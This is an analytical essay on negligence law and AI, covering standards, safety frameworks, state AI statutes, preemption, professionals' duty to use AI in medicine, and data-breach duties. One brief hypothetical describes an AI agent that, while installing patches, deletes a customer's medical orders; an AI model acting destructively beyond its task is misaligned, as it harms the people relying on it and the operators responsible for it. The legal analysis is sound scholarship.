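Many trades publish standards that record their customs or describe what they would like the custom to be. A published standard may come from an official body, a committee of experts or a single company. For AI, the best-known standards include the voluntary Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

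To see how courts treat such documents, Hurwitz and Lu searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", and for the names of bodies that write technical standards. They read the results and kept 107 cases with a relevant discussion of a standard. The cases concern ladders, forklifts and power lines, among other things, and hardly any involve AI. Hurwitz and Lu warn that the sample is not comprehensive. It also leaves out disputes that settled before a judge wrote anything, and these may have been the ones in which a standard most clearly favored one side.

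Hurwitz gave ChatGPT the case summaries and detailed outlines, had it look for patterns and draft the main parts of the study, and then revised the draft himself. Some errors remain. One footnote attributes to Hand a quotation about "collective and cumulative learning" that does not appear in *Hooper*, and another merges a Pennsylvania case and a New York case into one. The study's general finding is probably sound because it agrees with the Restatement and well-known decisions, but a lawyer should read any individual case before relying on it.

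The cases show that the same standard can help with one issue and be useless for another:

| What the standard was meant to prove | Example from the survey | A possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Breach or defect | *Bhoodai* (2022): jurors could weigh international standards as one factor among several | A developer did not follow the NIST framework |
| Feasibility | *Sappington* (2008): a later standard could support the claim that a more stable lift had been possible | A 2027 testing standard shows that a test was possible in 2026 |
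| Knowledge | *Fillingane* (2002): a 1975 standard could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974 | A 2027 standard does not prove what developers knew in 2026 |
| The user's own fault | *Whyte* (2003): the court excluded a standard on using hammers, because jurors might have mistaken it for law | A developer cites its own advice to users |
| A false claim about the product | *Herrera* (2023): an expert could testify that a company advertised compliance without testing for it | A company advertises an AI audit that it never had |
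| Punitive damages | *Hernandez* (2015): a forklift maker's compliance defeated the claim for them | A developer shows that it took recognised precautions |

The difference between *Sappington* and *Fillingane* matters most for AI because AI standards change quickly. A later standard may help show what was technically possible earlier, but not what a reasonable firm would have known at the time.

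Whether a company complied with a standard rarely decides a case by itself. Many standards set only a minimum, and a company that handles an unusual danger may have to do more. A standard may also apply to someone other than the defendant. Several judges refused to let claimants use federal workplace safety rules against manufacturers, because those rules bind employers. An AI standard written for developers may similarly prove little against a retailer that bought the model.

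Parties can also challenge a standard because of who wrote it. In *Fayerweather v. Menard* (2003), there was evidence that the committee behind a standard did not represent a broad cross-section of those affected. AI standards are open to the same challenge if employees of a few large developers write most of them.

ISO/IEC 42001 describes how an organisation should manage risk, not how safe a model must be, so a certified developer could still release a model that encourages a child to harm himself. The claimant would accept that the developer had a risk process but argue that the process ignored this risk.

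A published standard can have limited effect at trial. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, one of the first big trials over automated driving, Tesla wanted to use an engineering standard that sorts driving systems into levels of automation to show that its system required a driver's full attention. The judge allowed this over the claimants' objection, but in August 2025 the jury ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million. Jurors don't give reasons, so nobody can say how much weight they gave the standard.

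### Safety frameworks and internal policies

Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Because each company writes its own, a framework is closer to an internal policy than to an industry standard. But a commitment that appears in most frameworks is evidence of an emerging custom.

A company's own policy can be used as evidence against it. In *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp* (2006), a Massachusetts criminal case, a truck without a working back-up alarm reversed into a police officer and killed him. The company's policy required such alarms, and the court treated the breach of that policy as evidence of negligence. In *Negligence & AI*, Och (2026) expects claimants to use AI companies' policies and public statements in the same way, especially while no single federal standard exists.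 If a company has promised to follow "best practices", a jury could judge its conduct against that promise and find that it fell short.

Using a company's internal policies as evidence against it seems to punish companies for setting themselves high standards. Suppose one developer promises five safety tests and runs four, while its competitor promises two and runs two. Only the first developer broke its own policy, even though it ran more tests. Courts reduce the unfairness by treating internal policies as relevant but not decisive, so the first developer can argue that four tests were enough. A claimant who says that the promise itself created a duty usually has to show something more, such as that people relied on the promise or that it increased the danger. Och advises companies to keep their policies but make them realistic, and to be able to prove that staff follow them.

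Breaking a promise is most damaging to a developer when the promise also shows what the developer knew. A developer that named a danger in its framework and described a test for it can hardly argue that the danger was unforeseeable or the test impossible.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

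The Accord's commitments are voluntary, so breaking one is not a breach of statute, but they are still useful evidence. When six of the largest companies in the field agree to hire outside auditors, each of them will find it hard to argue later that an audit was impractical. A claimant could also quote Hand against a large developer that refused to join, arguing that some firms thought the precaution necessary and the others were too slack. The argument is weaker against a start-up with twenty employees, which may not be able to afford the same audit.

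The Accord's deadline limits its use as evidence. A company without an outside auditor in November 2026 had not missed the deadline, so a claimant injured that month would need other evidence that reasonable care already included an audit. From January 2027, a signatory without an auditor will have broken a specific public promise. Even then, the lack of an auditor is a rather poor basis for a negligence claim, because the claimant would have to show what an auditor would have found and what the company would then have changed.

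The standards for internal controls may be more useful to claimants, if they describe particular steps such as limits on who can copy a model. They may also help defendants, who will say that they did everything the government and the industry had agreed on. If a court followed the pattern that Hurwitz and Lu found, it would consider that argument and then ask whether the agreed steps were enough for the danger in question.

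### When a statute sets the standard

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a claimant can prove breach by showing that the defendant violated a safety statute meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm that occurred. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man was driving a buggy at night without the lights that New York law required, and a car hit it. Judge Cardozo held that leaving the lights off without an excuse was negligence in itself, not just evidence that a jury could weigh or ignore.

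A violation does not always have this effect. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient injured by an unlicensed practitioner argued that practising without a licence was proof of negligence. New York's highest court disagreed, because the lack of a licence did not show that the treatment was careless. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), the same court excused pedestrians who had walked on the side of the road that a statute told them not to use, because traffic on the other side was much heavier and obeying the rule would have put them in more danger.

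Vague statutes usually only inform the jury's decision. A law that requires a "safe workplace" is less specific than one that requires headlights, so the court largely has to decide what it requires. States also differ in how much weight they give a violation. In California, a violation creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut. English courts ask whether Parliament intended to let injured people sue for breach of the statute. If it did not, the breach is at most evidence of negligence.

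Obeying a statute is normally not a complete defence. In 1928 a federal law required radios only on steamers carrying 50 or more people, and it covered transmitters for calling for help. Neither judge in *Hooper* thought this excused the owner of a tug that could not receive a weather report. Some state legislatures have given compliance more weight. Hurwitz and Lu cite a Texas law that presumes a product is not defective if it meets federal safety standards, although claimants can rebut this by showing that a standard was inadequate. A Michigan law went further and protected makers of federally approved drugs almost completely. Some states give companies with recognised cybersecurity programmes a similar but narrower defence.

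### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train the largest models, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

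An injured person might still try to use a violation of SB 53 to prove negligence. Whether this works should depend on which duty the developer broke. Failing to post the framework on a website resembles the missing licence in *Brown*, since it does not make a model more dangerous. Failing to run a test that the framework promised is closer to the missing lights in *Martin*. SB 53 strengthens the argument from broken promises because the largest developers now have a legal duty to do what their frameworks say, though this duty may also encourage them to promise less.

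The kind of harm is a bigger obstacle. The framework must deal with catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A family suing over one user's suicide, or a retailer's customers suing over an ordinary data theft, would have trouble arguing that these provisions aimed to prevent that harm. These plaintiffs could still offer the violation as evidence that the developer was generally careless, but a judge might exclude it as more prejudicial than useful.

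New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties on large developers but gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so a claimant cannot base negligence per se on it for conduct in 2026. A company that reports an incident after ten days would meet California's usual deadline but miss New York's. Neither deadline determines how soon the company should have warned its users, who may need to know within hours.

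### No defence that the AI acted by itself

California Civil Code section 1714.46, also in force since 1 January 2026, applies when a claimant alleges that AI caused harm and sues someone who developed, modified or used it. The defendant may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Suppose the retailer lets an AI agent install patches, and the agent deletes a customer's medical orders. The retailer cannot defend itself by saying that the agent made its own decision. But the section does not make the retailer automatically liable, because the customer still has to prove breach and causation, and the retailer can still argue that the deletion was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly to blame. The retailer might show that it had tested the agent thoroughly and limited its access, and that the developer had changed the model overnight without telling anyone.

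The forbidden argument may be difficult to separate from the permitted ones. A company clearly cannot argue, "The agent did it, not us." Arguing that no reasonable company could have predicted what the agent would do raises the question of foreseeability, even though it rests on the same behaviour. The section will probably matter most to companies that gave an agent wide powers and then stopped watching it, since they have few other defences.

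### When federal law displaces state claims

Congress can override state negligence law, which lawyers call preemption. It did so expressly for certain medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that people injured by a device that had passed the strictest federal review could not bring state claims that would have required a different design. Courts can also find a state claim preempted because it conflicts with a federal rule or because Congress meant federal law to govern a whole field.

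Federal regulation does not by itself bar a negligence claim under state law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a 1987 car argued that it should have had an airbag. The federal rule had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of restraints so that different kinds could be introduced gradually, and the Supreme Court barred the claim because it would defeat this purpose. But in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court allowed a claim by a musician who lost her arm after being injected with a drug whose label federal officials had approved, because federal law did not prevent the company from giving a stronger warning.

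A federal AI rule could follow either pattern. If an agency deliberately let developers choose among several ways of protecting a model from theft, a developer could cite *Geier* against a claimant who argued that only one was acceptable. If the agency only set a minimum, *Wyeth* would be the closer precedent, and the developer might still have to do more than the rule required.

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also asked for a proposal for a federal law that would override many of them. But a president cannot abolish state negligence claims by executive order. Hurwitz and Lu describe such orders as instructions to agencies, which may affect what courts consider foreseeable or usual in the industry. Congress had earlier considered a ten-year moratorium on state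 AI regulation, but the Senate removed it from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. In April 2026, Och wrote that claimants were turning to negligence because there was still no comprehensive federal AI legislation. The Accord is voluntary, so it does not displace their claims either.

Some legislators have proposed bills that would protect developers directly. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would shield a developer from many civil claims over errors made when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its model with a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish information about how the model works and where it fails, and it would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. SB 813, a California bill from the same year, originally offered developers certified by private oversight bodies a defence against injury claims.

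Shields like these would give developers the certainty that voluntary standards do not, and might persuade some to disclose weaknesses they would otherwise hide. But a legislature has to decide in advance what a developer must do to earn the protection, and AI changes faster than statutes do. A developer that met every condition set in 2025 might have no legal reason to adopt a cheap and effective precaution discovered in 2026. Without the shield, a court following *Hooper* could require the developer to use that precaution even if none of its competitors did.

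## Judging professionals who do not use AI

In an ordinary negligence case, industry custom is only evidence of reasonable care, as in the tugboat case *The T.J. Hooper*. But a doctor who did what respected colleagues would have done usually wins. This gives professionals who don't use AI a good deal of protection, because for some years many of their respected colleagues won't be using it either.

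### Bolam and Bolitho

The English rule comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered serious fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctor gave without relaxant drugs or manual restraint. Doctors disagreed at the time about whether these precautions did more good than harm. Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently. The jury found for the hospital.

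Judges can decide for themselves whether a tug needs a radio, but they have no good way of choosing between two schools of psychiatrists. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, explains the rule of deferring to professional practice as a proxy, in which the court adopts the profession's existing judgment of the risks and benefits.

The House of Lords set a limit in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), where Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a court may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, though he thought this would rarely happen. A doctor had failed to come when a nurse called her to a two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties, and the boy suffered a cardiac arrest. The doctor said that she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come. An expert supported that choice, and the boy's family lost.

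In *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), a family doctor did not send a man with a head injury back to hospital for further examination. An expert defended the decision, but the court found it indefensible because the consequences of a bleed were so grave, even though the risk of one was small.

A patient who claims that a doctor was negligent for not using AI can't win just by calling an expert who uses it, because the doctor can call an expert from another responsible group that does not. While a profession is divided over a tool, doctors who use it and doctors who avoid it will often both be safe from liability. The patient can still win once hardly any responsible doctor avoids the tool, or if those who avoid it can't give a logical reason.

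### Helling and the American rule

In most American states, jurors have traditionally judged a doctor by what other doctors in the field customarily do, and the claimant has needed an expert to explain that custom to them. The rule has weakened. In 2000, the law professor Philip Peters counted about a dozen states that had expressly refused to be bound by medical custom. In 2024, the American Law Institute approved a restatement under which a jury can find customary care inadequate.

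The most famous departure from the rule is *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling saw two ophthalmologists for nearly ten years, mostly about irritation that they attributed to her contact lenses. When she was 32, they measured the pressure in her eyes and found glaucoma, which had already destroyed most of her side vision. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 had the disease. The jury found for the doctors.

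The Washington Supreme Court reversed the verdict and held the doctors negligent as a matter of law. The test was simple, cheap and harmless, and the blindness was irreversible. The court quoted Holmes in *Behymer* and Hand in *Hooper*, so it held ophthalmologists to much the same standard as Hand had held tug owners.

The court did not calculate what testing would cost or how many false alarms it would produce. If each test had cost $5, finding one case would have taken 25,000 tests and $125,000, which may be worth spending to save a young woman's sight. But if the test had also given a false alarm for 2 percent of healthy patients, doctors would have worried and re-examined about 500 people for each real case, and the follow-up could have harmed some of them even if the test itself was harmless.

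Washington's legislature responded to *Helling* in 1975 with a statute meant to restore the professional standard, but in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979) the same court held that the *Helling* rule still applied. Few courts in other states followed *Helling*. A later survey by the law professor Jerry Wiley suggested that many ophthalmologists in Washington had been testing younger patients before the decision, so the experts may have misdescribed the custom that the court rejected.

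AI that reads a scan for a few dollars looks a lot like the inexpensive eye pressure test in Helling v. Carey. One difference is that Helling's doctors already had the instrument and knew how to interpret its readings, while many doctors today have neither access to the relevant AI tool nor training in it.

### The UK taskforce's statement

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applied the English rules to AI. Lavy and colleagues, who drafted its statement, treat AI as a tool like any other. They ask whether a competent professional of similar seniority and specialism ought to have used AI for the same task (quoted in Legal Futures, *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*). The answer depends on any rules and guidance from professional bodies and on expert evidence about what competent people in the field do.

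Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* sets out the statement's three examples:

- A radiologist does not use an AI system that is extremely effective at identifying cancerous tumours and that could have been bought at a reasonable cost.
- An auditor does not use AI to look for anomalies and fraud among a very large number of similar transactions, which people could not practically review one by one.
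- A solicitor in a large case never suggests AI-assisted document review to the client.

The solicitor's obligation is the easiest to meet, because it takes one paragraph in a letter and the client can say no. It also has some support in existing practice, since litigants in the Business and Property Courts, where the example is set, must already consider review software if they have more than 50,000 documents and explain any decision not to use it. The auditor has a harder task, but the alternative to AI is to leave most transactions unread. The radiologist's case is the most difficult, because a competent human can read the scan and the patient's complaint is that a machine would have read it better.

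According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), Lavy and colleagues write only that a radiologist who does not use an "extremely effective" AI system may face criticism, especially if that decision could not withstand logical analysis. That is the *Bolitho* test, so a radiologist with a defensible reason should still be safe from a finding of negligence. They also describe reasonable care as "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", which rules out any general duty to use AI. They do not say how effective the system must be, or who should have bought it.

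A professional cannot satisfy the statement by using just any tool. Lavy and colleagues think professionals are likely to be negligent if they fail to oversee an AI system's output or if they use a new or untested system without proper checks. They expect professionals to be able to explain to clients, at least in broad terms, how the system works.

The statement has no legal force. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that helped with it, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that it is neither legal advice nor a proposal for reform. The statement covers only unintended harm. It leaves out data protection and issues arising from public authorities' use of AI, although it discusses the duty of a National Health Service (NHS) trust to its patients. English judges will probably still take it seriously, because the taskforce's members include three senior judges, according to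 5RB's *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published*. One of them is the chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales.

In *Damned if you do and damned if you don't*, Vos (2024) had already told a meeting of professional negligence barristers that a doctor who refuses to use an available AI tool to diagnose cancer might be liable, as might an accountant who audits a company without using AI to check for fraud. He also asked how a court could decide that 99 percent accuracy was good enough for an AI system and 95 percent was not. The statement does not answer that question.

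### Whether better average accuracy creates a duty

The law professors Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr and the computer scientist Joelle Pineau argued in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that once a machine is demonstrably better than doctors at a type of diagnosis, existing malpractice law will require doctors to use it.

If a hospital can read scans in two ways at the same cost, and one misses 26 cancers in every 100 while the other, which uses AI, misses 20, the hospital needs a reason to choose the worse method. Under *Bolitho*, that reason has to be logical. "Nobody can explain how the AI does it" is a weak reason. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it worked, because trials had shown that it did, and an experienced radiologist can't always explain why a shadow looks wrong. If courts wait for the profession to change its habits, hospitals that keep using the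 worse method in this example will miss six more cancers in every 100 in the meantime.

Berz makes the best case on the other side, first published in 2024 in *From Optional to Obligatory* on Oxford Law Blogs. She accepts that a doctor could in principle be liable for not using AI, but argues that the AI's statistical superiority isn't enough to make the doctor liable, because a doctor often can't tell what it means for a particular patient.

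A tool's published accuracy may not hold at a particular hospital, because the hospital's patients may differ from the people whose records the developer used. A tool that does better overall may do worse for a minority group or for people with rare conditions. Berz cites research in which machine-learning models failed to detect up to two-thirds of critical injuries. AI tools for the same job also vary widely in accuracy. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* describes a comparison of seven systems on the same 5,235 chest X-rays. The best detected 77.8 percent of the visible lung tumours and the worst 20.8 percent. Three systems found more tumours than the radiologists' reports had, and four found fewer. A professional who met a duty to use "AI" by relying on one of those four would have done worse for patients with tumours.

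Berz's other problem is that a tool that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor being judged. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a model that outperformed 61 percent of 101 radiologists. The other 39 percent would have had little reason to defer to it. Radiologists seldom know which group they are in, and the weaker ones may be the most confident.

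Berz proposes that doctors should have a duty to use a tool only when a regulator has approved it, a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and doctors can find out what it is for, what data it was trained on and where it fails. She would then expect doctors to use it or explain why they did not. She would accept that the tool was unavailable, that the patient fell outside its intended use or that the patient refused, but not a vague dislike of the tool. Doctors would have a duty to follow a particular recommendation only if they could also understand, in medical terms, why the tool had made it.

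These conditions give doctors a date they can look up, which average accuracy does not. But NICE might take years, and *Bolitho* exists partly because official opinion can lag behind the evidence. Berz's argument about individuals works well for a doctor deciding whether to overrule the machine about one patient, but less well for a hospital deciding whether to buy a system. The hospital has to choose for thousands of patients whom nobody has examined yet, so it must rely mostly on average results, checked for important groups of patients.

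### The risk of over-reliance

Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau worried about the duty to use AI that they predicted. They thought a doctor and a machine might at first do better together than either would alone, because they make different mistakes. But as the machine improves, a doctor who overrules it takes a growing legal risk, and hospitals come under pressure to leave the diagnosis to the machine. Medical records then fill up with the machine's diagnoses, which engineers use to train the next machine, and mistakes become harder for any human to notice. They therefore proposed changing the standard of care so that doctors keep a meaningful part in diagnosis.

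There is some evidence that using AI can make professionals' own judgment worse. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment in which people reading mammograms became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong. In another study, doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of the colonoscopies they performed without AI before it was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those they performed without it afterwards. That study compared two periods without a control group, so something else may have caused the drop. Sánchez considers the evidence of harm too limited to establish how large or lasting these effects are.

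The review also covers a randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis from written cases. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 92 percent working alone. Doctors with access to it scored 76 percent and doctors without it scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A duty to use the model would barely have helped these doctors' patients. The patients would have benefited only if the doctors had deferred to it, which is the habit that Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau feared. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a written case is much tidier than a real patient. But the trial suggests that lawmakers may have to choose between the most accurate diagnosis and keeping a doctor in charge of it.

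### Breast screening as a test

The evidence for AI in breast screening is better than for almost any other medical use of AI. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022 to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the system marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms so that either one or two radiologists read each one.

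*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

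| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
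| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In a trial, AI-supported screening found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings and no significant increase in false alarms. A hospital that rejected such a system would struggle to argue that it was protecting patients from an unproven machine. The trial also avoids Berz's problem of comparing the machine with a particular doctor, because it compared two complete ways of running a screening programme.

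The results for interval cancers are less impressive. The AI group's rate was 12 percent lower, but the margin of error runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers set out to show that AI support was not much worse on this measure, and they succeeded. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers, roughly 82 against 93. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have turned up at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper from July 2026, takes the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

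A woman who sues over a missed cancer will often have an interval cancer, so the 12 percent figure is more relevant to her complaint than the 29 percent figure, though it is much less certain. The 29 percent figure will still sound impressive to a judge.

The trial tested one version of one product, Transpara 1.7.0, in a country where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the United States one radiologist usually reads it, so an American hospital would have no second reading to eliminate and can't assume the same results.

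Official guidance has moved more slowly than the evidence. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oncological prevention*, Silvia Deandrea, president of the Italian screening group Gisma, says European recommendations had envisaged using AI alongside two radiologists reading each mammogram. New Italian guidance suggests that two radiologists need not read every mammogram, which is much closer to what the Swedish researchers did. A hospital that adds AI but keeps both radiologists would follow the older European advice but forgo most of the labour saving.

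The UK is still running its own trial. Health Research Authority's *EDITH* describes a plan to include 660,000 women at 30 screening centres in England over about four years, and University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet*, dated May 2026, was still inviting women to take part. An earlier British study found over 10 percent more cancers with AI, but University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* says researchers need to do more to measure the benefits and any harms. While the national programme is testing whether to adopt AI, a responsible body of opinion supports an English radiologist who reads mammograms without it. On this evidence, British radiologists do not yet have a duty to use AI in breast screening, though good results from the trial could create one fairly quickly.

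### How mock jurors judge radiologists

English judges would decide these cases by reading expert reports, but American doctors have to think about jurors. Several experiments suggest how jurors might react.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested how 2,000 American adults judged a doctor who chose a drug dose after receiving advice from an AI system. The patient was harmed in every version of the story. When the system recommended the standard dose, participants judged a doctor who accepted the advice more favourably than one who rejected it. When it recommended an unusual dose, they did not judge a doctor who rejected the advice more favourably than one who accepted it.

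In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a diagnosis. Some read about a missed brain bleed, and the others about a missed lung cancer. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

| What the radiologist did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
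|---|---|---|
| Used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| Used AI, which also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Used AI, which found it, and disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The same, but jurors learned that half of the AI's alarms were false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Ignoring a correct AI warning clearly put radiologists at the greatest legal risk. Their risk was slightly lower when the AI made the same mistake they did than when they used no AI, but that difference was small enough to be chance. These results support Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau's prediction, because a radiologist who knew about them would be tempted to follow every warning. They also give hospitals a reason not to buy the tool, since radiologists are judged more harshly when the AI was right and they were wrong.

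Telling jurors about false alarms removed the effect for the brain bleed but made little difference for lung cancer. Lawyers for a radiologist should probably present those figures anyway, because most people badly misjudge them. Berz gives an example in which 1 percent of women have breast cancer, a test detects 90 percent of cancers, and it wrongly flags 9 percent of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, the test correctly flags nine and wrongly flags about 89, so a radiologist who doubts an alarm will be right about ten times out of eleven.

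Another experiment suggests that the order of work also matters. Medical Brief reports that Michael Bruno, a radiologist at Penn State, and colleagues gave mock jurors another case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that AI had identified. How the hospital had fitted AI into the radiologist's work affected the jurors' views of the radiologist's liability.

None of these experiments tests how jurors judge a refusal to use AI. The radiologist who worked without AI in Bernstein's study missed a diagnosis but had not refused to use an available tool. Jurors might be much harsher if they heard that the radiologist had an excellent tool available and did not use it.

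### When the hospital has not bought the tool

Suppose two radiologists at an NHS hospital read a woman's mammogram in June 2025 and see nothing wrong. In August 2026 another doctor finds that she has breast cancer. Her lawyers run the 2025 mammogram through an AI system, which marks the place where the cancer was later found.

The radiologists could not have bought the system or connected it to the hospital's computers. Uploading the mammogram to a public chatbot would have risked breaching the patient's confidentiality, and Berz considers the use of an unapproved device strong evidence of negligence. Using AI was therefore not a precaution open to them, so a court would ask whether they read the image as carefully as competent radiologists do without AI. If the tumour was plainly visible, they may be negligent for missing it, regardless of what the AI system can do.

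The woman might also complain that nobody told her about AI-supported screening elsewhere. English doctors must tell patients about reasonable alternative treatments. But in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors use professional judgement to decide which alternatives are reasonable, subject to the *Bolam* test. In June 2025 few British radiologists would have considered AI-supported screening a reasonable alternative.

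The taskforce's phrase about reasonable cost fits the hospital much better than the radiologists, because the hospital could have bought a system. NICE's *Artificial intelligence in mammography* (2021) lists one product at between £0.60 and £3.00 per examination. At those prices, a unit that screens 30,000 women a year would have paid between £18,000 and £90,000. If it had matched the Swedish results, it would have found about 42 more cancers a year, for no more than about £2,100 each, and its radiologists would have had far fewer mammograms to read. Cost still looks like a poor defence, even though the hospital would also have had to install the system, train staff, investigate the extra findings and complete compliance steps. Berz counts 29 such steps for adopting AI in the NHS, 20 of them legally necessary.

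The hospital's better defence is the state of the evidence in June 2025. Hernström and colleagues had published the Swedish detection figures three months earlier, but the interval-cancer results did not appear until January 2026. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) notes that no earlier economic study had used data from a prospective trial. The hospital was also following a national programme that had not adopted AI. It could reasonably say it was waiting for British results, and a judge applying *Bolitho* would probably accept that as logical.

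Her lawyers may point out that a hospital owes its patients a non-delegable duty, which means it remains responsible for work it hands to somebody else. Clyde & Co and Mandagere both describe the taskforce's example of an NHS trust that uses a defective diagnostic tool and cannot escape liability by blaming the supplier. That duty would help the woman if the hospital had used a bad system, but it does not require the hospital to buy a good one.

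A hospital can be liable for how it organises care even when no individual doctor was careless. In *Bull v Devon Area Health Authority* (1993), a hospital spread over two sites took more than an hour to get a suitable doctor to a woman giving birth to twins, and the second twin suffered brain damage. The Court of Appeal held the health authority liable. A hospital could face a similar claim if it knew it had too few radiologists to read mammograms on time and turned down an approved and endorsed AI system that would have halved the work.

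An American case more closely resembles a failure to provide an AI tool. In *Washington v. Washington Hospital Center* (1990), a healthy woman suffered permanent brain damage from lack of oxygen during surgery in 1987. A monitor that measures carbon dioxide in the breath could have given an early warning, but the hospital had not supplied one. Some other teaching hospitals already had these monitors, and professional guidance encouraged their use without requiring it. The hospital's head of anaesthesia had asked for them, warning that without them the hospital would fall below the national standard of care. The District of Columbia's highest court upheld the jury's verdict against the hospital.

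That request is a useful model for radiologists today. A radiologist without a budget can do little more than write a dated memo that names the tool, cites the trial and asks the hospital to consider buying it. If a patient sued, the memo would help the radiologist and make it much harder for the hospital to say that nobody had thought of buying the tool.

Once the hospital has bought an approved and endorsed system and trained its staff, leaving it switched off is the radiologist's own decision. A court applying *Bolitho* would be unlikely to accept "I don't trust computers" as a logical basis for that decision. A radiologist who uses the system and disagrees with its output should write down why at the time, ideally with a reason drawn from that patient's images and history.

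## Judging organisations attacked with the help of AI

Courts do not give a hacked retailer the deference they often give doctors. The retailer may also have to satisfy several laws that define adequate security differently.

### Reasonable security in negligence

American states disagree about whether a company owes a duty to protect the personal data it holds. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves stole the Social Security numbers and bank details of 62,000 current and former employees of a Pennsylvania hospital group and used them to file false tax returns. The state's highest court held that the employer owed its employees a duty of care because it had required them to hand over the data and had then, they alleged, stored it on an internet-connected system without proper safeguards.

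In *Department of Labor v. McConnell* (2019), a state employee had emailed a spreadsheet of personal information to the wrong people, and Georgia's highest court refused to recognise a general duty to safeguard such information. In *Ramirez v. Paradies Shops* (2023), a federal appeals court still let a negligence claim under Georgia law proceed after a ransomware attack, because a large employer could have foreseen one.

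None of these courts decided what reasonable security was. Data-breach cases usually settle, as the Equifax case did, or end on an early motion, so there is very little case law on what breaches the duty of care.

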